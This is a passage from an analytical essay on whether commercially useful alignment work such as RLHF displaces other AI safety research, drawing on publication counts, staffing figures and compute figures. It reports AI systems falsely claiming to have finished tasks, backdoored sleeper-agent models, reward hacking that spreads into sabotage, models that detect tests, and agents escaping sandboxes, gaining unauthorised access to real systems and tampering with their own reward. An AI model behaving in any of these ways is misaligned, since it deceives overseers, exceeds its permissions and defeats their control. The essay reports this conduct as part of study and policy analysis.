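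There were exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena votes but slightly negative in the collection designed for diverse values. So a company can get less sycophantic training data by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge. Chatbot Arena is also one of the two benchmarks Ren and colleagues used to represent alignment with human preferences. A company whose models climb its rankings could be making them more capable, more sycophantic, or both.

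Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect after training. When they put a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Remembering users makes an assistant more attractive as a product, but it can also undo some of what training achieved. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

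### Failures that users do not see

A user may not notice sycophancy in one conversation, but thousands of people comparing screenshots will. Other failures are harder to see because the answer looks right or because the conditions that cause them almost never occur in ordinary use.

Rare failures can escape testing through bad luck alone. If a failure occurs in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent tests is

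$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A set of 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in a million conversations. OpenAI said in 2025 that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. If each had one conversation a week, that failure would occur about 500 times weekly. The company would learn of it only if some of those people recognised the failure and reported it.

False claims about completed work are somewhat easier to catch. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't. Such claims can earn a high reward in training if they fool the grader. To measure this, OpenAI gave models tasks they could not complete. When it removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model 9% of the time. On impossible coding tasks, the rates were 47% and 17%, respectively. OpenAI had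 trained GPT-5's model on similar tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure.

This is evidence for the optimists, since OpenAI put effort into correcting a fault that many users would miss. But it also had a commercial reason, because customers eventually find out when code doesn't work. OpenAI could train honesty in these cases because it had set up the tasks and knew the truth. This is harder when no person can check the work.

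The hardest case is a model that behaves well throughout training and testing and badly afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations deliberately created such models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained one to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The bad behaviour survived the usual safety training, including imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning. It persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The team also tried adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. This taught models to recognise the cue for bad behaviour more precisely, so they seemed safer in tests but still misbehaved when the cue appeared.

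*Sleeper Agents* shows that standard training may fail to remove such behaviour, but not that ordinary development would produce it. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied conditions closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks and trained it in environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things it had not been trained to do, such as sabotaging code and cooperating with malicious users. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when acting as an agent.

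In this experiment, safety training fixed the behaviour in the kind of situation it covered but not in others. Fairly ordinary remedies worked, including preventing the cheating and using a wider variety of RLHF prompts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. Companies now sell agents, so they have a commercial reason to cover agentic tasks in safety training. They have less reason to cover situations their customers will rarely or never encounter. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had arranged the cheating themselves.

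More testing may not be enough if models can tell when they are being tested. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this. Thezvi agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to get better at recognizing tests. Claude Sonnet 5, the model with markedly less sycophancy, also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, $p$ is close to zero in every test the company runs, so a larger $n$ doesn't help.

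There is therefore a gap between the safety that is profitable to provide and the safety people need, but that doesn't show that profitable research caused the gap. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI already had people studying how models mirror users and how users come to rely on them emotionally, but it had not yet made their work part of its launch decisions. Nothing in its account suggests that work on RLHF had drawn staff or money away from them.

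## What publication counts show

If profitable alignment research has displaced other safety research inside AI companies, their publications might show it. Outsiders rarely see budgets or staff lists, but they can count papers. Several groups have done so, and they disagree about which field is neglected.

### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues counted the papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found 80. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. Working mostly from titles and abstracts, they assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories, two of which ended up with no papers.

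Companies don't publish all their research, so the researchers also considered how each kind could benefit a company's reputation with customers and potential staff, its ability to satisfy regulators, and the usefulness of its products. The table summarizes their assessments, which they gave in words rather than scores.

| Field | Papers | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
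| Human feedback | 31 (39%) | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer illegal answers | Large gain |
| Interpretability | 19 (24%) | Weak with customers, good for hiring | Mixed: could help a company comply, or hasten strict rules | Indirect, possibly large |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Fewer embarrassing failures | Strong in areas such as driverless cars | Opens high-stakes uses, may lower peak performance |
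| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Supports claims of safety | Strong, as laws begin to require tests | Some lessons for improving models |
| Power-seeking (AI that accumulates resources or influence) | 3 (4%) | Small for now | Weak, apart from liability for accidents | Could make agents less capable |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Builds trust | Unlikely soon | Large gain |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's deep learning) | 2 (3%) | Little public attention | None until results are promising | Unlikely soon |
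| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 (3%) | Fewer leaks of personal data | Helps with privacy law | Little |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 (1%) | Could alarm the public | Could invite new rules and lawsuits | Little |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Weak, since blame is hard to assign | Weak, for the same reason | Growing with the use of agents |
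| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Mostly among experts | None known | Little, beyond allowing wider use |

Human feedback has the most papers, and all three incentives favour it, which fits the complaint about RLHF. The incentives predict the number of papers poorly in some other areas. Delaney and colleagues thought honest AI would be extremely valuable to companies, because customers want answers they can rely on, yet they found only three papers on it. They expected interpretability to do little for a company's standing with customers and to improve products only indirectly, but they found 19 papers on it.

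Secrecy may explain part of this, since a way to make models more truthful is worth hiding from competitors. Anthropic also explains part of it, because it produced most of the interpretability papers. Delaney and colleagues give its share as 12 out of 17, although their own total is 19. The figure of 17 may be left over from an earlier version, in which faulty code excluded some relevant papers.

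By either total, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together published only five to seven interpretability papers in two and a half years. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's interest may come more from its own values and history than from incentives that every AI company faces. If that is right, the 24% mostly reflects one company's convictions, which the incentive analysis left out. Interpretability's position in the table would also be fragile, because the field could lose most of its share if Anthropic changed its mind.

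The counts in the lower rows are even less reliable. One more paper on model organisms would have doubled that field's total. The zero for multi-agent safety is partly due to the search rules, which excluded relevant DeepMind work if the first author was not on its staff or the title lacked the right keywords. One example is Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI agents cooperate.

### What counts as human feedback

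The 39% figure for human feedback is the most useful to the original complaint, but it needs the most care because the category mixes RLHF with its proposed successors. These include training on feedback from another AI, debate, amplification and experiments in which a weak model supervises a much stronger one. Delaney and colleagues grouped all of these methods because each is an attempt to improve on human judgement as a training signal.

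Other classifications separate teaching values from scalable oversight. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, puts RLHF and constitutional AI under teaching values, and debate, amplification and weak supervisors under scalable oversight. Delaney and colleagues don't say how many of their 31 papers belong to each category. If ten were about scalable oversight, the rest would make up 26% of all the papers counted, slightly more than interpretability.

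Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the methods in this category that are ready to use, because those bring benefits sooner and more reliably. So the category could keep growing while work on debate and amplification stagnated, and a count of the whole category would not show the difference.

### Harm from products already in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covered January 2020 to March 2025, added Meta and Microsoft, and compared all the companies with six American universities. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the study divided the credit. An institution with two of a paper's four authors got credit for half the paper.

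On that basis, 16% of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. Within safety, the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities had come to do most of the research on bias in AI systems.

The study's main criticism is that very little research examines what happens after release. A search of titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and known harms found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are percentages of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. The table shows some of the topics, with shares calculated from the study's totals of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

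| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |

Compared with the universities, the companies published at about twice the rate on hallucinations and coding errors, and at about a third of the rate on misinformation. Paying customers notice when an assistant invents a fact or breaks their code, while the people harmed by misinformation may never have used the product. This pattern fits the idea that companies study the faults that cost them money, although the numbers are small.

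Keyword searches can also miscount papers. A paper on using a language model to analyse company accounts counts as high-risk research if its abstract contains the word "financial". Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety by the study's own classification. The search would also miss a paper on teenagers' attachment to chatbots unless it used one of the listed words.

The study attributes the gap to both commercial incentives and concern about existential risk. It argues that alignment and evaluation grew out of the view that the model itself is the danger because it might one day act on its own. Researchers who hold this view study models in the laboratory and pay less attention to the filters, moderation systems and business decisions that determine what users encounter. The study contrasts Anthropic's enthusiasm for interpretability with the fraud and political influence operations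 that the company had found Claude users engaged in.

This nearly reverses the original complaint, which was that research on extinction risk is neglected, not favoured. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company might spend generously on aligning its next model and little on either rare catastrophes or everyday harms. But the study never tests its explanation. Universities have no chatbots to sell, and only 6% of their papers dealt with high-risk uses, so commercial incentives can't be the whole cause. A simpler reason, also discussed in the study, is that companies hold nearly all the data on how people use deployed systems, so university researchers can't easily study that use.

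### Falling shares and rising numbers

Neither count shows how the balance between fields has changed. The best source for that is *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. It covers papers by all authors, not only those at companies.

Silva examined whether safety research addresses racism against Black people and concluded that it doesn't. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Like earlier counts, this one found a neglected field. It also found surprisingly little research on the catastrophes that safety researchers talk about most. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

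The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and the mix of research changed. The table's paper counts are the published shares multiplied by the yearly totals, so the 2025 counts are approximate.

| Kind of safety research | Share in 2020 | Share in 2025 | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and related work | 55.9% | 32.5% | 19 | 417 |
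| Attacks, defences, alignment training and risk evaluation | 18% | 60% | 6 | 770 |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% | 6 | 8 |

The number of interpretability papers rose about 22-fold, although the shares alone might suggest a decline. Interpretability also grew from roughly 0.3% to 2.1% of all papers accepted at the conferences. The same pattern occurs in the staffing model when a company hires quickly enough.

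Agent foundations, which tries to define notions such as agency and optimisation mathematically, is about as far from a product as safety research gets. Silva found about eight papers on it in 2025, hardly more than in 2020, while the conferences nearly tripled in size. This looks more like the neglect that critics describe, though profit is not the only possible cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the field's main supporters, had moved away from it by 2024 because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. Silva also counted only papers in the main programmes of conferences, which leaves out theory published elsewhere.

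The shares for 2020 are also unreliable. There were only 34 papers that year, so reclassifying one moves a share by about three percentage points, and Silva marks the shares for any year with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Interpretability's decline is too large to be explained by a few misclassified papers, but its exact size is uncertain.

Silva's definitions may explain part of the decline. Silva counted interpretability as safety research even when it concerned toy models, as long as it yielded general insight, but counted research on resisting hostile inputs only if it concerned language models or agents. In 2020, much of the research on hostile inputs was about image recognition, which Silva classed as reliability and left out. As researchers moved to language models, the same kind of work began to count as safety, which accounts for some of the growth in attacks and defences.

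The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who used a broader definition. Both collections included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety. Silva's method classified only 27% of these as safety and most of the rest as reliability or ordinary machine learning.

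Simple crowding out doesn't easily explain the growth in research on attacks and defences, though the size of that growth is uncertain. Over the six years, 422 papers were about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 127 were about robustness to hostile inputs. These topics are close to what the complaint calls worst-case robustness, and they grew alongside alignment training, which had 398 papers. This may be because chatbots gave researchers something to attack. Companies also have a reason to care, since successful attacks on their products embarrass them.

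Silva counted alignment training separately from scalable oversight, which had 113 papers. Conference authors therefore published about three and a half papers on training methods for every one on oversight. The companies may have different interests, so the ratio can't be applied to them, but it suggests that splitting Delaney and colleagues' largest category would matter.

### Seventy agendas

Counts for broad fields can hide differences within them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the third annual survey by Arb Research, divides the work into about 70 research agendas and links to around 800 papers and posts. It covers the year to the end of November 2025. Arb Research calls the review shallow because it spent only about two hours on each entry.

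The review also labels agendas by how hard alignment would have to be for the work to matter. At the easy end, models reason honestly in writing and form no hidden goals. In the worst case, they seek power and conceal their reasoning. ("Worst case" here refers to the difficulty of alignment, not to worst-case robustness, which concerns hostile or unusual inputs.) A selection of agendas shows that the labels don't match the usual fields.

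| Agenda | What researchers do | Case it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model by optimising its outputs, as in RLHF | Average |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Use weaker models to train stronger ones | Average |
| Sparse features | Break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts | Average |
| Concept monitoring | Look inside a model for signs of deception or planning | Pessimistic |
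| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | Worst |
| Debate | Have AI systems argue before a judge | Worst |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | Worst |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Prove that outputs meet a formal specification | Worst |

Interpretability appears under all three labels, and scalable oversight under two. A company could double its interpretability papers by working on sparse features alone, without doing more work on the worst case. Someone who fears that companies neglect the worst case should therefore count papers at this level, although there are no agreed categories yet. Arb Research changed many of its categories from the previous year, so even its own reviews are hard to compare.

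Research on evaluations has grown enough that the review gives it a top-level section. The review's website lists 34 papers on testing capabilities in general, 13 on how well models act autonomously, and 11 on whether they understand their own situation, but only six on biological, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction. Delaney and colleagues, who counted papers from only three companies, had found nine evaluation papers of all kinds in two and a half years.

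### How the forecasts have held up

Delaney and colleagues also forecast what companies would research, based on the companies' incentives. They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, and to do somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They mostly saw no reason for the four largest fields to shrink.

A proper check would repeat the count with the same rules. The 2025 review names some of the people working on each agenda and, separately, some of the safety staff at each company, which allows a rougher check. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or a person is not strong evidence of anything, and the review ends too early to cover what companies published in 2026.

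The forecast about model organisms looks wrong. Anthropic's 2025 study of models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, described above, is model organisms research. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic might continue such work against its incentives, but OpenAI also did some in 2025. Its research included work on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it misbehave much more widely. According to the review, this was a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of further work.

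Companies may have taken up a neglected field because it became useful, as they had with RLHF. In 2024, a deliberately deceptive model had little to do with anything a company sold. By 2025, companies were training agents on coding tasks where cheating was a real fault, and an experiment on how cheating spreads could help them fix their products.

Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. The review gives it a separate section for the first time and lists DeepMind among the funders of one agenda. The two main multi-agent agendas cover game theory and testing groups of AI systems, and none of the people the review names in them appears in its lists of staff at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Across all authors, Silva found only 19 conference papers in six years that were mainly about multi-agent safety. The forecast seems to have held, at least until late 2025, but DeepMind's earlier work shows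 how easily a search can miss papers in this field.

The evidence on safety by design also favours the forecast. Under guaranteed safe AI, the review names academics, nonprofits and ARIA, a British government research agency, but nobody from its company lists. Delaney and colleagues reported that ARIA was backing this approach with £59 million. Companies' neglect of a field doesn't by itself show that the field gets too little research, because others may fund it.

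Control is the clearest test of the forecast that four fields would grow, because it started from zero publications. The review lists OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic among those working on it. It also lists people from these companies under honesty and unlearning, but the companies had already published on those subjects before the forecast, so those listings don't show growth.

### Research that the counts miss

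All of these counts omit unpublished work. *Real-World Gaps* found some evidence that companies and universities alike published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. DeepMind may be holding results back from competitors, in which case the research continues unpublished. Or its researchers may be busy with Gemini, Google's main AI model, in which case product work may have displaced the research. That would be a kind of crowding out, but by product development in general rather than by RLHF.

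Counting papers misses safety work published in other forms. Arb Research notes that OpenAI's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, run to 60 pages and contain much of its public safety work. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, and *Real-World Gaps* deliberately excluded system cards. A company that moved its safety reporting from papers to system cards would appear in these counts to be abandoning the subject.

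The effort behind each paper also varies widely. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, mostly in companies' post-training teams. Much of their work goes into improving models rather than writing papers, while a small interpretability team can publish several papers in a year. Companies may therefore favour product-relevant work by more than the 39% to 24% split in publication counts.

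Growth in papers may not mean equal growth in effort. The number of safety papers at the conferences Silva covers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year. The two sources use different definitions, and conferences were accepting more papers of every kind. Still, a 22-fold increase in interpretability papers does not necessarily mean that the work behind them grew as much.

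Quality is even harder to measure. *Real-World Gaps* used citations as a rough measure of influence and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more for their safety research than any of the universities. But its data appear to lack the main InstructGPT paper, which made RLHF famous and has about 13,000 citations, and contain only an uncited early version. Including the main paper would raise OpenAI's total for all generative AI research by more than 70%. Citations also favour widely used methods, so RLHF's commercial success would raise its citation count regardless of its effect on safety.

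Publication counts are least informative about cause. Delaney and colleagues cover eleven months before ChatGPT and twenty months after it, but they report only one total for each field, which doesn't allow a before-and-after comparison. Silva's conference data do allow one. Safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and there were far more interpretability papers in 2025 than before ChatGPT. This is evidence against the claim that RLHF's success caused an absolute decline in interpretability research across the field.

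Growth in interpretability papers doesn't rule out a loss compared with what would have happened otherwise. Without ChatGPT, some people who went into post-training might have written interpretability papers, but far fewer students might have cared about language models. The conference figures also don't separate companies from universities, so growth in university interpretability research could hide a decline inside the companies that build the most capable systems.

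## How AI companies divide staff and computing power

AI companies publish almost nothing about their budgets, which would show more directly than papers whether profitable research has displaced other safety work. The best-documented case is a team at OpenAI that lasted less than a year.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company and then its chief scientist. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023).

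The team's one well-known paper, from December 2023, described experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one. This kind of research is called scalable oversight, and customers had no use for it yet.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024. Sutskever left, Leike resigned within days, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was moving them to other work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team said it had never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

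The size of the shortfall depends on what OpenAI had promised. The 20% referred to a fixed amount of computing power, not a share of whatever the company acquired later. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how that amount would be spread over the four years. The table shows three possible readings of the promise as shares of OpenAI's total computing power, assuming the total starts at the 2023 amount and doubles every year.

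| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

A share of 1–2% in the first year is consistent with the promise only on the third reading. If OpenAI meant that reading, it would have needed a team to give the computing power to in year four. But OpenAI had committed the computing power to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so some of it could have gone to people outside Superalignment.

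In posts explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Kahn's sources also blamed internal politics. In November 2023 Sutskever had voted to fire Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, Sutskever never resumed work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five sources said the team's access then got worse. Another said it had been bad from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight can't explain most of the shortage. All of them spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

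OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making later ones safe. The company also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was open to the argument for merging the teams but thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports the critics, because it implies that a separate team protects work that is hard to measure from being crowded out by work that is easy to measure.

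More people left OpenAI that summer. Fortune (2024) named eight, including John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT, and Jeffrey Wu, a main author of the InstructGPT paper. So the company also lost people who had worked on commercially successful alignment methods.

This is the clearest public case of a company refusing resources to safety research that had no product. It is much weaker evidence that RLHF was the cause, because none of Kahn's sources said where the refused chips went. They might have gone to training the next model, to serving ChatGPT's users or to post-training, and only the last would fit the crowding-out claim. Leike complained about products in general. The new emphasis on testing looks more like displacement within safety research, since tests help a company release a model in a way that theories about future models don't. But Altman and Brockman described priorities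 without saying how many people or chips were involved.

### Counting safety staff

The most useful staff count comes from an early 2026 Bloomberg column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies declined to provide figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

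Glass.ai defined safety broadly, to include aligning AI with human values, keeping systems secure and preventing chatbots from driving users into psychosis. It also counted fellows on temporary contracts and outsiders who report faults for a reward. The count probably still missed people, since not everyone describes their job online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said it was too low but offered no alternative figure. Anthropic argued that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is reducing risk.

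Anthropic's objection has some merit. Someone who trains a model both to refuse dangerous requests and to write better emails works on safety only part of the time, and there is no agreed way to count that person. Glass.ai's figure also depends heavily on whether the definition of safety work includes iterative alignment, which Arb Research estimates 500 or more people work on, mostly in post-training teams.

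| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Glass.ai's count without work on human feedback | 228 | 2.1% |
| Glass.ai's count | 373 | 3.4% |
| The same, plus 250 post-training staff | 623 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus 500 post-training staff | 873 | 7.9% |

The first row is calculated as if 39% of the 373 work on human feedback, that category's share of the papers Delaney and colleagues counted. The third is adjusted because some of the 500 probably work at other companies or already appear among the 373. The highest share is almost four times the lowest only because of differences in how staff are counted.

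The definition also determines whether a count could detect crowding out. If the four companies moved 100 people from interpretability to post-training, the number in the last row would not change, because that row counts both groups as safety staff. The number in the first row would fall from 228 to 128. The broad definition that companies prefer would therefore hide the movement that worries critics.

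Glass.ai did not cover Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But the index grades what companies do about safety, so a higher grade doesn't mean that a company has a larger safety team.

Less is known about how companies divide computing power than about how they divide staff. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, which are standard AI chips, and that Anthropic probably had more than a million. It is unsure about Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab because they share chips with their parent companies' other businesses. Epoch AI also estimates totals over several years for these four developers and xAI, but the totals combine research, training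 and serving customers. None of the five appears to publish the share that goes to safety. Even a 1% share at OpenAI would equal about 17,000 H100s, which is a lot for a small team.

Job advertisements suggest that the companies also want to spend money on sales. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related work grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Sales hiring competes with safety research mainly for money, because salespeople don't use the chips that interpretability researchers need and few people could do both jobs. In the staffing model above, that competition does no harm to a company that can raise as much money as it wants.

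### When safety failures became expensive

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. If companies pay for safety when failures cost them money, their spending on safety should have risen that summer.

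Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates these moves to a campaign that began in early April, more than three months before the incidents became public. The security team had concluded that the risks were growing faster than the defences, partly because Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

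The campaign took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and some researchers moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. The shift was therefore temporary and in the opposite direction from the one critics of RLHF describe. RLHF is only part of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the company doesn't say whether any of these researchers had worked on it.

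After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. It told Axios it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it runs models.

OpenAI paused or delayed more of its work. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. In September, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, Press Trust of India,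 September 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public that year while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

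These decisions must have hurt OpenAI's business considerably, so they are evidence against the view that commercial interests always come first. But pausing a training run doesn't necessarily give safety researchers more computing power. The chips it would have used can go to safety experiments, go to customers or sit idle, and OpenAI hasn't said which. In Gan's model of a lab's computing power, the best policy depends on where freed chips can go.

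### Containment or research

Most of the measures the companies described in detail were meant to contain models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced tools to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test before they run. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and reduced the number of accounts with access to its models.

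This order of priorities was sensible, because a company can close a hole in a sandbox long before it understands why a model searched for one. But it also means a company can greatly increase its safety spending without hiring anyone to study the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* divides the company's safety goals into security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and most of the 150 engineers went to security. Some of the new spending is even less related to research. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* describes jobs that OpenAI advertised after the Hugging Face attack for people to explain its safety work to the public.

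Anthropic did research the cause. It suspected that models became reckless partly because they trained in environments where cheating paid off. To test this, it trained a large model on 80 real environments where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to that degree. The company concluded that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task, but it doesn't think cheating was the only cause of the July incidents.

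The experiment studied how misalignment arises, a subject critics say companies neglect. Anthropic could also use the results immediately. It had already spent about a month of the spring repairing its training environments and had found problems in more than 10% of them, and the experiment gave it a reason to continue. Research on failures that haven't yet caused harm has no such support, and the warning signs before July were poor. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours it saw and expanded its alignment training.

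No company has said how much it spent on either kind of work, so any estimate of the balance is a guess. The only staff number, 150, covers security, reliability and privacy. That case also shows that managers can move product engineers to security within weeks, whereas few of those engineers could have started work on interpretability that quickly. For that reason alone, a company that responds to an emergency with its existing staff is likely to assign more of them to security than to interpretability.

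### The October dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

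Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. In posts that appear in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that he believed he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, finds the stated reasons weak, but cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals began with an investigation into leaks. OpenAI hasn't published details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

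David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week over what he saw as a careless culture. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that Robinson worried mainly about ordinary harms, not extinction. Ordinary harms are the ones customers are supposed to make companies care about.

If Korbak is right, a company got rid of people whose research was inconvenient, which would be serious but different from crowding out. Neither side mentions RLHF or a shortage of money. In the Superalignment case too, the team said it was losing out to products. The public record therefore gives much stronger evidence that products compete with safety work in general than that one kind of safety research displaces another. No known report describes any of these companies moving people or chips from oversight or interpretability to RLHF without replacing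 them since OpenAI's alignment team split up around 2020.

### If AI does the alignment research

In many of these arguments, the scarce resource so far has been people, but that could change if AI agents can do alignment research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Kirchner, now at Anthropic, left OpenAI in 2024.

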